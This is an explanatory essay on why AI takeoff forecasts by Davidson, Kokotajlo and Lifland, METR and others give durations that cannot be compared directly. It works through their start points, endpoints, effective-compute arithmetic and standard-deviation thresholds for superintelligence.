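# Comparing AI takeoff forecasts that define superintelligence differently

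## Why two takeoff durations may not measure the same thing

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level, or at least highly useful, to far beyond human ability. A short takeoff would leave governments and AI companies little time to react to early signs of danger or to do safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones. It would also make it easier for one developer to pull far ahead of the rest. Several researchers have built quantitative models of takeoff, and people usually quote a single duration from each model, in most cases a median.

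Davidson (2023) estimated a median takeoff duration of about three years in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated about one year in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario AI 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland may well expect a faster takeoff than Davidson does, but the two figures alone do not show this, let alone that they expect one three times as fast.

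Davidson measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could automate all of them. Kokotajlo and Lifland start at a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding work of AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. They stop at artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. So Davidson's measure ends roughly when AI matches human professionals, while theirs continues well past that point.

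Davidson's best guess is that the next stage takes less than a year, going from AGI (AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional) to AI that very significantly surpasses humans at those tasks. He says this was not his main focus. This estimate's endpoint is much closer to Kokotajlo and Lifland's than the endpoint of his three-year estimate is, and the threefold difference disappears when this estimate is compared with theirs.

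### Compute, software and orders of magnitude

Developers train an AI model by running a very large number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. People in the field call this computing power "compute" and count the operations in FLOP (floating-point operations). Chips are only part of the story, since a developer with better algorithms gets a more capable model out of the same number of operations. Effective compute combines the two: it is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP spent with 2025 software may be worth ten spent with 2020 software. For the largest training run in the world he writes

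effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent.

These quantities grow by many factors of ten, so forecasters count in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a tenfold increase, and 6 OOMs is a millionfold increase.

Software progress means gains from better algorithms, data and methods with physical compute held fixed, while hardware progress means better or cheaper chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that a company can use an improved algorithm almost immediately to train a better AI, whereas an improved chip design takes a long time to produce at scale. They therefore focused on software and assumed no increase in training compute during takeoff. Davidson let all three factors in the equation grow. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the successor to the AI 2027 forecasts, also includes growth in compute.

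Effective compute is less well defined than a physical unit. To call an algorithm ten times as efficient, one must specify the level of performance it reaches with a tenth of the operations, which requires some measure of performance. The AI Futures Project made this point in a 2026 update to its model, adding that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability seems "increasingly fraught". Its website now shows an index of benchmark results by default.

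### A duration as the gap between two crossings

A little notation makes it easier to see where two forecasts differ. Let x(t) be the quantity that a forecaster tracks, such as the share of tasks that AI can automate, at time t. For any level y, let

T(y) = the first t at which x(t) reaches y.

If a is the start point and b the endpoint, the duration of takeoff is

D = T(b) − T(a).

The value of D therefore depends on the choice of x, on both thresholds, and on the path that x follows between them.

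How long a takeoff lasts can depend on what is measured. The essay *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a hypothetical economy in which the AI-driven part starts small but grows faster than the rest, so AI has no large effect on total output until it is almost at the transformative level. The takeoff would then be slow if measured by the technology and fast if measured by GDP. For this reason, Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* separates the takeoff of AI capabilities from the takeoff of AI's impact on the world. Regulation and other bottlenecks could spread the impact of a sudden advance over decades, but the impact could also unfold faster than the capabilities did if people adopt more advanced AI with shorter delays.

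The choice of start point also affects the length of a takeoff. Davidson calls his 20% start point "fairly arbitrary". He explains that a few isolated successes, such as automated driving, could carry AI past 5%, and that by 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note from an organisation that evaluates AI models, starts takeoff later than Kokotajlo and Lifland do. It uses "takeoff" for the period after the superhuman AI researcher, an AI that matches the best human researchers and not only the best coders. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, that milestone arrives about four months after the superhuman coder. Adopting METR's start point would therefore shorten their one-year takeoff by roughly a third, even if their views on how AI will develop stayed the same.

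The path determines how much time a given distance takes. If effective compute grows at a steady rate, the arithmetic is a single division:

D = gap in OOMs ÷ growth in OOMs per year.

The *Takeoff speeds report* works through an example with a gap of 6 OOMs. Spending grows at 30% a year, FLOP per dollar at 40% and software efficiency at 40%. With continuous compounding, these rates add up to 110% a year, or about 0.5 OOMs a year, so crossing the gap takes about 13 years. At that pace, an endpoint one OOM further away would add about two years. But progress would not stay steady if AI sped up its own development. Davidson's best-guess scenario has a gap of 4 OOMs. With the thresholds fixed, takeoff lasts about 12 years if human investment alone drives progress and about 5 years once AI automates part of the research.

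The word "first" in the definition matters because some quantities cross a threshold more than once. The *Takeoff speeds report* considers timing takeoff from the year in which world output grows by 5% to the year in which it grows by 20%. But by the report's figures, world output had already grown by more than 5% in 2006, so a literal reading would start the count before modern AI existed. The report therefore requires the growth to come mainly from advances in frontier technology, and excludes recovery from a war or disaster. The duration also has no finite value if x never reaches b. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for this possibility with an 80% interval for the arrival of ASI that runs past 2100. Davidson's simulated percentiles, by contrast, cover only the runs in which AI can automate every task by 2100.

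### Where forecasters have put the boundaries

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the classic definition of takeoff as the time between human-level machine intelligence and superintelligence. According to Robin Hanson's review of the book on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. Bostrom also defined a "civilization baseline", the level at which a machine equals the combined intellectual capability of all present-day humanity, and placed it between the human level and the far end of the scale. Kokotajlo and Lifland instead compare an AI with the best individual professional in each field. This difference matters little with categories as wide as Bostrom's, where one year and three years both count as moderate, but it becomes important when readers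 want to know why two forecasts differ by a factor of three.

Ajeya Cotra, writing at Planned Obsolescence, objects that both ends of the classic definition are "very slippery". Forecasters who expect AGI within a year or two, she observes, tend to have a milder form of it in mind, so they overstate the time from AGI to radical superintelligence. In the notation above, they have lowered a and left b in place. The other end is also hard to fix, because it is difficult to say how far beyond humans an AI must be without naming things it can do in the real world. She proposes physical technology as a yardstick. The measure is how many years of progress, at the average pace of the last 20 years or so in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, will fit into one calendar year once AI does the scientists' intellectual work. On the fast view she describes, AI becomes vastly superhuman within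 months while physical technology barely changes, and centuries' worth of inventions then follow within months, weeks or even days.

Davidson wrote that he was "not aware of a very principled way" to specify the start and end of takeoff. A rise in annual GDP growth from 5% to 30% would be easy to measure, but AI capabilities could grow explosively while bottlenecks delayed their effect on output. He settled on the share of cognitive tasks that AI could automate, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020, and accepted that this share would be hard to measure in practice.

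The *Takeoff speeds report* lists other ways to define the start and end of takeoff. Takeoff could end when the world can run ten billion AGIs, or it could last from AI that doubles humanity's cognitive output to AI that multiplies it tenfold. It could also start when AI convinces more than 30% of world leaders that it will be transformative, and end when AI gives whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage. Davidson's framework can't directly forecast the time between those last two events. Someone would first have to translate both into quantities in the model, such as the number of AGIs or the rate of growth.

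So many definitions are in use that even specialists mix them up. Cotra's post lists Davidson's report among the works that measure takeoff mainly by economic output, though that report's headline duration is based on automated tasks. The AI Futures Project has largely replaced the term AGI with narrower milestones, and uses it only to refer loosely to those milestones as a group.

Most published durations fall into four families, according to what the forecaster tracks. Tom Davidson's model and AI 2027 each represent one. The third is based on economic output. Its best-known example is Paul Christiano's test, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. The fourth is based on the advance of the technology itself, without reference to people or the economy, as in Davidson and Tom Houlden's later model for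 the research organisation Forethought.

| What the forecaster tracks | Example | Start point | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can automate | Davidson | 20% of cognitive tasks | 100% of cognitive tasks |
| Lead over the best humans | Kokotajlo and Lifland | Superhuman coder | ASI |
| Economic growth | Christiano's test | World output doubles in four years | World output doubles in one year |
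| Effective compute | Davidson and Houlden | AI fully automates AI research | A chosen multiple of effective compute |

### What remains comparable

Durations from different rows of the table cannot be compared directly because forecasters have no agreed unit for expressing both endpoints. They have no accepted way to calculate how many orders of magnitude of effective compute separate matching the best human experts from exceeding them by a set margin, or how fast the economy would then grow. Rough conversions are still possible where someone estimates such a relation and defends the estimate.

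Some comparisons need no conversion, because reaching one milestone entails having reached another. An ASI in Kokotajlo and Lifland's sense can already do every cognitive task that a human professional can. Their median therefore implies that the median time from a superhuman coder to AI that matches professionals at every cognitive task is about a year at most. It sets no lower limit on that time, and it does not settle how long Davidson's interval would last on their assumptions. His interval starts at a different event and ends only when the world has enough computing power to run AI in place of every human doing those tasks, which their definition of ASI does not require.

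Definitions can account for very large differences between forecasts. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The researchers' median for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues also conclude that people with similar training and the same data often disagree even when they share a definition. Using the same endpoint for two takeoff forecasts may therefore not remove the disagreement between them, but it shows how large the remaining disagreement is.

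To compare two headline durations, a reader first needs to identify the quantity each one tracks and its start point and endpoint, then match the remaining assumptions. Forecasters differ over whether compute keeps growing, for instance, and since its 2026 update the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. The reader can then move the endpoint within a single model and see how far the duration shifts. The mismatch hardly matters if the shift is a few weeks, but if it is years, the reader has to convert one endpoint into the other, and the result can be no more accurate than the estimate that links them.

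## Durations that end when AI can do every task

Davidson's three-year estimate comes from his Full Takeoff Model, a simulation of how investment and automation raise the effective compute of the world's largest training run. Its 20% and 100% marks are the share of cognitive tasks that AI "could readily automate", so comparing the estimate with another forecast requires knowing what that phrase covers.

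### What counts as automating a task

Davidson counts as cognitive any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does. This covers more than office work. For example, a plumber's cognitive tasks include seeing and hearing the problem and deciding second by second what to do. The definition excludes only the purely physical part of the job, so AI could perform 100% of cognitive tasks without being able to turn a wrench.

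The word "readily" sets two conditions. Organisations would have to find it profitable to do the engineering and rearrange the work so that AI could perform the task, and they would have to be able to finish within a year if they made it a priority. A task counts even if nobody has automated it, such as contract review that a law firm could profitably hand to AI within a year but prefers not to. The measure therefore includes tasks before their automation appears in economic data.

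"Automating" a task also requires enough computing power to replace everyone doing it, whereas Davidson would count even a single copy of a sufficiently capable system as AGI. In the notes Open Philanthropy published with the report, he estimates that this requirement changes the duration by less than a year. The effect is small because training an AI takes far more compute than running one. On his best-guess figures, the world could run about ten trillion AGIs by the time anyone had trained the first.

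Such an abundance could even make the endpoint arrive earlier. Developers can often get better results from a weaker model by letting it think for longer, and Davidson thinks this could shrink the training run needed for full automation by 1 to 3 orders of magnitude. AI could then automate every task before developers had trained a model that was AGI without the extra thinking time.

Davidson weights tasks by their economic value, so he can also express the start point in money. World output was about $100 trillion a year when he wrote, and about half of it paid for human labour. Automating 20% of that labour would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year. Automating 1% would be worth about $0.5 trillion, according to Open Philanthropy's notes.

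### From a compute gap to a number of years

To estimate how many years takeoff will last, Davidson first expresses the difficulty of tasks in effective compute. His effective FLOP gap is the ratio of the effective compute needed to train AI that can perform all cognitive tasks to the amount needed to train AI that can perform only 20% of them. In his best-guess scenario, the 20% level requires the equivalent of 10³² FLOP using 2020 algorithms and the 100% level requires 10³⁶, a gap of 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs). He considers gaps from about 1 to about 8 OOMs plausible.

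The evidence for this number is weak and conflicting. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had a training run about 300 times as large as that of its predecessor, GPT-2. Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about 5 OOMs. A comparison with human brains gives a smaller figure. People with brains 10% larger score about 5 IQ points higher, and by what he calls a heroic extrapolation, a brain ten times as large would score about 120 points higher, enough to cross the gap. A model ten times as large would need perhaps 10 to 100 times the training compute, or 1 to 2 OOMs. But this comparison leaves out the possibility that AI far surpasses people at some tasks while still failing at others. Such AI could automate many tasks early, which would widen the gap.

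The gap will be narrow if firms find it hard to automate only part of a job, because AI will then have to be almost good enough for the whole job before it reaches 20%. But the gap will exceed 5 OOMs if the first tasks need only training on problems that take seconds, while the last ones need training on work that takes months.

Next comes the speed. Without any help from AI, Davidson expects global spending on AI compute to double about every three years, FLOP per dollar to double at a similar pace at first, and software efficiency to double every 2.2 years. He puts the resulting growth in effective compute at about 0.4 OOMs a year. Developers can also devote a growing fraction of the world's AI chips to a single training run. While that lasts, growth is about 0.7 OOMs a year. The average over the whole gap is about 0.5, so

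4 OOMs ÷ 0.5 OOMs per year = 8 years.

Davidson describes this as roughly how long takeoff would last if people used the AIs only for demonstrations and never deployed them. The Full Takeoff Model includes bottlenecks that the simple division leaves out, which lengthen the estimate from 8 years to 12. Adding automation then shortens it to about 5 years.

Automation has this effect because AI takes over part of the research that improves AI. If AI can do a share s of research tasks, human researchers can concentrate on the rest. As long as AI keeps up with them, the amount of research done each year rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Large numbers of AI workers can raise it further, up to a limit that depends on how much the remaining human tasks slow down the rest. Davidson's best guess for that limit is 1/(1 − s)³. On that guess, automating half of all research tasks would multiply yearly research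 by between 2 and 8.

A toy model in Open Philanthropy's notes gives nearly the same saving as the full simulation. Let u be the fraction of the gap that AI has yet to cross, falling from 1 to 0. Without automation, AI crosses the gap at a constant speed of 1, so the final fraction f takes a time f. With automation the speed is 1/u, which rises as less remains, and the final fraction takes

∫₀ᶠ u du = f²/2.

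Takeoff begins with 20% of tasks already automated, so f is 0.8. The time falls from 0.8 to 0.32, a factor of 2.5.

By the same formula, crossing the final tenth of the gap takes only 0.005 of the 0.32 units, or about a month of a five-year takeoff. In the toy model, it therefore hardly matters whether the endpoint is 90% or 100%. Starting at 50% instead of 20% matters more, shortening takeoff by about 60%. The small effect of the endpoint depends on the last tasks needing no more additional compute than the earlier ones did, and on AI research accelerating until the end. If a few tasks need far more compute than the rest, the last few per cent could take up much of the takeoff.

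### The range of results

Because the inputs are so uncertain, Davidson also reports a Monte Carlo analysis, which runs the calculation 10,000 times with each input drawn at random from between a conservative and an aggressive value. The median takeoff is 2.9 years, shorter than the five years of the best-guess scenario.

Some combinations of inputs imply that AI could already have automated more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research in 2023. Davidson considered this false and redrew the inputs in those cases. This often eliminated wide gaps, so the median gap fell to 3.3 OOMs and the median takeoff to about four years. The simulations also allow for AI research being easier to automate than other work. When AI can automate 20% of tasks in the economy, it might already automate 40% of research tasks, so it would be speeding up its own development as takeoff begins. This shortens takeoff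 by about another year.

Davidson then adjusted the results, using rough judgment, for what the model omits. He added about ten percentage points to the probability of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because capabilities might jump suddenly. He also made takeoff generally about 30% longer, because companies need time to deploy AI, gather data and move staff to new work. The table gives the number of years between when AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks in the general economy and when it can do 100%.

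| Percentile | Simulations | Davidson's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 10 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 20 |

The two medians are nearly equal, but his own range is much wider than that of the simulations. Even in the simulations, the 90th percentile is more than 15 times the 10th. Kokotajlo and Lifland's one-year figure would fall well inside this range if it measured the same interval.

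The compute needed for AGI affects the result more than any other input. Davidson's main analysis uses a median requirement of about 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which he acknowledges is high compared with some other estimates. When he reran the simulations with a median of about 10³¹ FLOP and the same start point and endpoint, the median takeoff fell to 1.7 years, with 10th and 90th percentiles of 0.5 and 6.1 years. Two people who use his definitions can therefore make forecasts that differ by more than a year just because they disagree about how much compute AGI needs.

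### The clock stops at AGI

Davidson's interval ends about where Bostrom's begins. In Open Philanthropy's notes, Davidson explains that he chose the earlier interval because he thinks the more important disagreement is about how quickly AI that is already hugely influential, but still below human level, reaches human level.

Davidson's estimate of less than a year from AGI to superintelligence is a separate judgement, for which he gives no table of percentiles. He reasons that AI software already doubles in efficiency about once a year through human effort alone. Once AGI exists, developers could run enough copies to increase the labour going into software research more than tenfold. The copies would also work without rest and perhaps think faster than people, so he expects the first doubling after AGI to take a month or less. He thinks it more likely than not that software progress would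 then keep speeding up until the total cognitive output of AI had grown by several orders of magnitude.

This could happen more slowly if improvements become much harder to find by the time AGI arrives, or if researchers have to wait for expensive experiments and months-long training runs. AGI might also need so little training compute that it arrives before the world has enough chips to run many copies. Davidson expects superintelligence within a year despite such barriers. But he does not set a measurable threshold for AI that "very significantly surpasses humans", so his estimate has a much vaguer endpoint than the three-year one.

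Adding the two estimates puts superintelligence within four years of the 20% mark. That is a reasonable rough guide to Davidson's view, but the median of a sum need not equal the sum of the medians. The two estimates also rest on different rates of software progress. For the main model, he assumed that algorithms for training AGI had been doubling in efficiency every 2.5 years, which he called conservative. At that rate, ten times the research labour would produce the first doubling in about three months, if progress rose in proportion to labour.

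### Which tasks make up 100%

A list of tasks goes out of date as the economy changes. People will do work in 2035 that nobody did in 2020, and AI will create some of it. With Davidson's fixed 2020 weights, AI could reach 100% while many people still earned a living from newer tasks it could not perform. Updating the list would delay the endpoint whenever people found new work to do. Updating the weights as well would reduce the weight of tasks that AI had already made cheap, since automated tasks tend to earn a falling share of income.

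Old tasks can also become unnecessary. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposal for tracking the automation of AI research task by task, gives the example of writing a memo that summarises key takeaways. Human researchers need such memos, but AIs might have other ways of communicating with each other. AI could therefore take over all the research without automating every task that human researchers do.

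The date at which AI reaches 100% also depends partly on the cost of running it. An AI that can do an accountant's work, but only for twice the accountant's salary, does not meet Davidson's profitability condition. In its notes, Open Philanthropy acknowledges both the role of cost and the changing list of tasks as weaknesses of the measure. It adds that whether AI can do one task may depend on whether it already does the neighbouring ones, which the model does not account for. A firm may gain little from automating one step in the middle of a process if a person has to prepare the input and check the output.

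The wording of the question also affects the forecast. In the 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median was 2047 when the question was about every task and 2116 when it was about every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that outperform people at all tasks should also be able to do all occupations, and a consistent forecaster would put the two dates close together.

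When they read about occupations, some respondents may have pictured employers replacing their workers, and others may have thought of the parts of a job that are hard to separate out as tasks. Davidson cites a 2018 finding by Brynjolfsson that most occupations include some tasks suitable for machine learning but few can be fully automated, and that firms usually have to redesign jobs to benefit. Whatever the explanation, the 69 years between the answers do not measure technical progress, so they don't belong in a takeoff forecast. Davidson's definition is closer to the question about tasks, and his median date for full automation, 2043, is close to the researchers' answer to that question.

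### Why Claude's 26% is not Davidson's 20%

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes a figure that resembles Davidson's measure: an estimate of the share of the company's AI research and development done by AI. Claude led about 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release. Someone who took this to mean that AI had passed the 20% mark might count Davidson's three years from that summer and expect full automation in mid-2029.

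Anthropic rated the work on Epoch AI's proposed six-level scale, which runs from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. At level 4, "Leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises it, corrects its course and approves the result. But supervision and approval are also cognitive tasks, and Davidson's measure requires AI to replace the people doing the work. IT之家 reported that none of the work Anthropic measured had reached level 5, so counting only that level would give a figure of zero.

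Anthropic's percentage also covers only AI research and development at one company, whereas Davidson's covers every cognitive task in the world economy. Davidson expects AI research to be somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so even a strict 26% in AI research would suggest a lower share elsewhere.

Anthropic, too, used recent tasks rather than a fixed list from 2020. It drew about 15,000 from its records for July 2026, when the company was already working with AI. According to IT之家, Claude examined how staff had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog pointed out another weakness of such measures: the fraction of work done by AI doesn't account for how AI changes what work a company does. If Claude makes it easy to run hundreds of minor experiments that nobody would have bothered with before,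 its share of the work rises even if it has replaced no one.

However, Anthropic estimated the work Claude was doing, while Davidson's measure includes whatever work AI could profitably take over within a year. AI's potential share of the work may therefore have been larger than its actual share.

Revenue gives a rough sense of how far AI's actual use was from 20% of the economy's tasks. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, quotes a Financial Times story that put annualised revenue at $65 billion for Anthropic and over $40 billion for OpenAI. Their combined revenue is about a fifth of the $0.5 trillion a year that Davidson equates with 1% of cognitive tasks. Customers may gain much more from AI than they pay for it, and other companies sell it too, but even ten times this revenue would correspond to only about 2% of cognitive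 tasks. Because this estimate is based on use, it doesn't rule out that AI could readily have automated much more.

The speed of AI development offers another check, at least for research tasks. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that help from AI explained much of the increase. If AI explained all of it, Davidson's formulas for the effect of automation on research would imply that AI had automated between 21% and 50% of research tasks. The true share would be lower if other causes, such as more computing power or more staff, also contributed. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much these causes mattered because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that its evaluators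 found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

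## Durations that end at a set lead over the best humans

The share of tasks that AI can automate stops at 100%, so it cannot measure how far AI has gone beyond human ability. The AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, measures this by comparing an AI with the people in a profession. Its takeoff duration ends when the AI's lead over the best person is twice the best person's lead over the median person. The size of this lead depends on which people the project counts and how it measures the distance between them. The project changed both between April and December 2025.

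### The milestones of AI 2027

Kokotajlo and Lifland use four milestones. One is the superhuman coder (SC), an AI that a company could run as 30 agents for every human researcher it employs, using 5% of its computing power. Each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. These tasks include implementing an experiment but not deciding which experiment to run. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, Lifland explains that a company would be indifferent between having a superhuman coder and having 30 copies of each of its human coders, all sped up thirtyfold.

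The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) meets the same standard for the whole job of AI research, which also requires research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them.

The superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) keeps the requirements for speed and copies, and adds a lead over the best human. If V is the value of a researcher's labour, the rule is

log V(SIAR) − log V(best) = 2 × [log V(best) − log V(median)].

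Kokotajlo and Lifland chose a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios, because it fits the spread of ability among AI researchers better than the plain value of labour would. To estimate the spread, they asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind to compare a version of their company where everyone was as good as its best employee with one where everyone was as good as the median. The median answer was that research would go 6.25 times as fast in the first company, or 3.25 times as fast if only research taste differed. A SIAR has to be above the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median, so its research taste would be worth roughly ten times that of the best human (3.25 × 3.25 ≈ 10.6).

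For artificial superintelligence (ASI), the doubled gap applies to every cognitive task. The AI's lead over the best professional must be twice that professional's lead over the median one, with both drawn from the whole field rather than a single company.

### What changed in December 2025

In its December 2025 model, the AI Futures Project measures takeoff from the arrival of the automated coder (AC), an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff using 5% of the company's computing power. The AC has to be only as productive as the human coders would be without AI, so thirtyfold speed and extra copies are no longer required. The requirement is still demanding. Lifland told AXRP that by the time an AI can fully replace a human coder, it will probably be much better than humans at most of the tasks involved. In the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median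 guess is that AI would be making coding about 20 times as fast by the time the AC arrives.

The December definition of the SAR drops the same requirements. The SAR must be able to do all the coding, and its research taste must be as good as that of a staff whose researchers are all at the level of the company's best. It may use 1% of the company's computing power to choose and interpret experiments.

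The project also added a milestone for general ability, the top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, this means it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States if it had the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It does not have to do all these jobs at once, but half of the country's AI computing power must be enough for it to do any 10% of them. An ASI must also be able to do 95% of remote jobs, but with the doubled lead over the best humans.

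| Milestone | April 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Start point | SC: codes 30 times as fast as the best coder, with 30 agents per researcher | AC: replaces all the company's coders, with no set multiple of speed or copies |
| SAR | Does the best researcher's job, with the same speed and copies as SC | Matches the best researcher's taste and can do all the coding |
| SIAR | Doubled gap in the logarithm of labour value, with the same speed and copies as SC | Doubled gap in standard deviations |
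| TED-AI | None | Matches top experts; can automate 95% of US remote jobs |
| ASI | Doubled gap at every cognitive task, relative to the median professional | Doubled gap in 95% of US remote jobs, relative to the median of all SAT takers if they had trained for the job |

Because any SC is also an AC, a takeoff measured from AC lasts at least as long as one measured from SC to the same endpoint. But the December endpoint is less demanding in some ways, since an ASI may now fail at up to 5% of remote jobs and doesn't need to be 30 times as fast as a person. The meaning of "ASI" can therefore differ between two forecasts from the same organisation, depending on their dates.

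### The standard-deviation rule, step by step

The standard deviation (SD) is the usual measure of spread in a population. If ability follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, about 84% of people fall below the point 1 SD above the median, and 99.9% fall below the point 3.1 SDs above it. The AI Futures Project turns this relation around to give an AI a position in SDs:

1. Take the people who do the job, such as the researchers at one AI company, and imagine an unlimited supply of others produced by the same process. The project suggests picturing parallel Earths.
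2. Find the fraction p of these imagined people whom the AI outperforms.
3. Convert p into SDs above the median with s = Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ(s) is the fraction of a normal distribution that lies below s.
4. The AI is a SIAR once s(AI) − s(top) = 2 × [s(top) − s(median)], where "top" is the best actual person.

The median person is at zero, so the last condition reduces to s(AI) = 3 × s(top). In a group of N people, the best one outranks all but about one in N of the imagined population, which gives

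s(AI) = 3 × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N).

The best of 1,000 researchers stands about 3.1 SDs above the median. A SIAR has to be another 6.2 SDs higher, at about 9.3. For ASI, the reference group is everyone who took the SAT, the American college admissions test, assuming they had all trained professionally for the task. About two million students take the test each year. The best of them would stand at about 4.9 SDs, which puts ASI at about 14.7.

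This rule requires only a way to rank people and AIs, not a way to value their work. It would give the same SIAR as the April rule if the logarithm of labour value were normally distributed, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed in their forecast. Each extra SD would then multiply the value of labour by the same factor, so doubling the gap in SDs would also double the gap in the logarithm of labour value.

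What 9.3 SDs means in practice depends on the size of that factor. According to a summary in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the announcement of the December model, a researcher 3.1 SDs above the median has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. If the pattern continued, a SIAR would have about 14 times (3.7 × 3.7) the best researcher's taste. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland raised his estimate of the factor from 3.7 to 4, which makes the SIAR about 16 times as good as the best researcher. The survey figure from April implied about ten times. The doubled gap hasn't changed, but the endpoint has become more demanding as estimates of the differences among human researchers have grown.

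### How the reference population moves the endpoint

The larger a population is, the better its best member usually is, and the rule triples that person's distance from the median. The table below applies the formula to groups of different sizes.

| People in the reference group | Best person, SDs above median | AI at the endpoint, SDs above median |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 | 7.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 9.3 |
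| 10,000 | 3.7 | 11.2 |
| 100,000 | 4.3 | 12.8 |
| 2 million | 4.9 | 14.7 |
| 100 million | 5.6 | 16.8 |

If the rule used each profession's actual members, an AI would need to reach 7.0 SDs in a field with 100 specialists but 12.8 SDs in one with 100,000. Each field's skill level would matter too, because a profession that admits only very able people has a high median. The AI Futures Project chose one reference group for all tasks to avoid such differences, but it did not specify which years of SAT takers to include. Counting several decades of test takers could bring the group close to 100 million and raise the threshold by about 2 SDs.

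The 9.3 SDs for SIAR and the 14.7 for ASI are on different scales, because an SD among a company's researchers is a different amount of ability from an SD among trained SAT takers. Suppose a company employs exactly the best 1,000 of the two million SAT takers. An AI at 9.3 SDs on the company's scale outperforms all but about one in 10²⁰ people drawn from that elite. Only one in 2,000 of the wider group belongs to the elite, so the AI outperforms all but about one in 10²³ of the wider group, which puts it at about 10 SDs on the wider scale. The best person is at 4.9 SDs on that scale. A SIAR would therefore be about 5 SDs ahead of the best human, while an ASI would have to be almost 10 SDs ahead, even in AI research.

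Kokotajlo and Lifland were already very unsure of this distance in April. They measured it in jumps the size of the one from SAR to SIAR, and their median guess was that going from SIAR to ASI would take 1.5 such jumps, with an 80% interval from 0.3 to 7.5. This 25-fold range excludes uncertainty about how fast AI would make the jumps.

### Standard deviations beyond any human

If everyone alive had trained as an AI researcher, the best of the eight billion would be about 6.3 SDs above the median. About one person in 10²⁰ would reach 9.3 SDs, and one in 10⁴⁸ would reach 14.7. If each Earth had one company with 1,000 researchers, it would take about 10¹⁷ Earths to produce one human who matched a SIAR.

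In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland speculated that far fewer Earths, a thousand or a million, might contain a person with about ten times the research taste of today's best, which they said corresponds loosely to a SIAR. Their own assumptions suggest a smaller improvement. With 1,000 researchers per Earth, a 3.25-fold gap between the median and best researcher, and a normal distribution of log labour value, the best researcher on a thousand Earths would have about twice the taste of today's best, and the best on a million Earths about three times. Reaching ten times would take a much larger pool of researchers or a distribution with more extreme individuals than the normal curve predicts. Kokotajlo and Lifland do think research taste looks heavy-tailed, but there is no data to check whether this holds beyond the best existing researchers.

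Human ability may also have an upper limit, however many people one samples. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, for example, could study for billions of years without ever matching the best chess programs. If no possible human could match an AI, the fraction p would be exactly 1, and Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite. Taken literally, the rule would put an AI barely past the human limit infinitely many SDs ahead, so the AI would become a SIAR as soon as it passed that limit.

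The model avoids this problem because it never looks up p in a real or simulated population. It assumes that an AI's position in SDs rises steadily with the logarithm of effective compute, and that research taste grows exponentially with that position. Above the human range, an SD is therefore a unit for a certain percentage improvement in research taste.

This makes the SIAR threshold testable. For Kokotajlo and Lifland, having ten times the research taste means needing a tenth of the experiment resources to make the same algorithmic progress. Researchers could in principle measure that for an AI far beyond any human, though they have started with AI closer to the human range. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 showed about the same research taste as human experts on tasks with verifiable answers.

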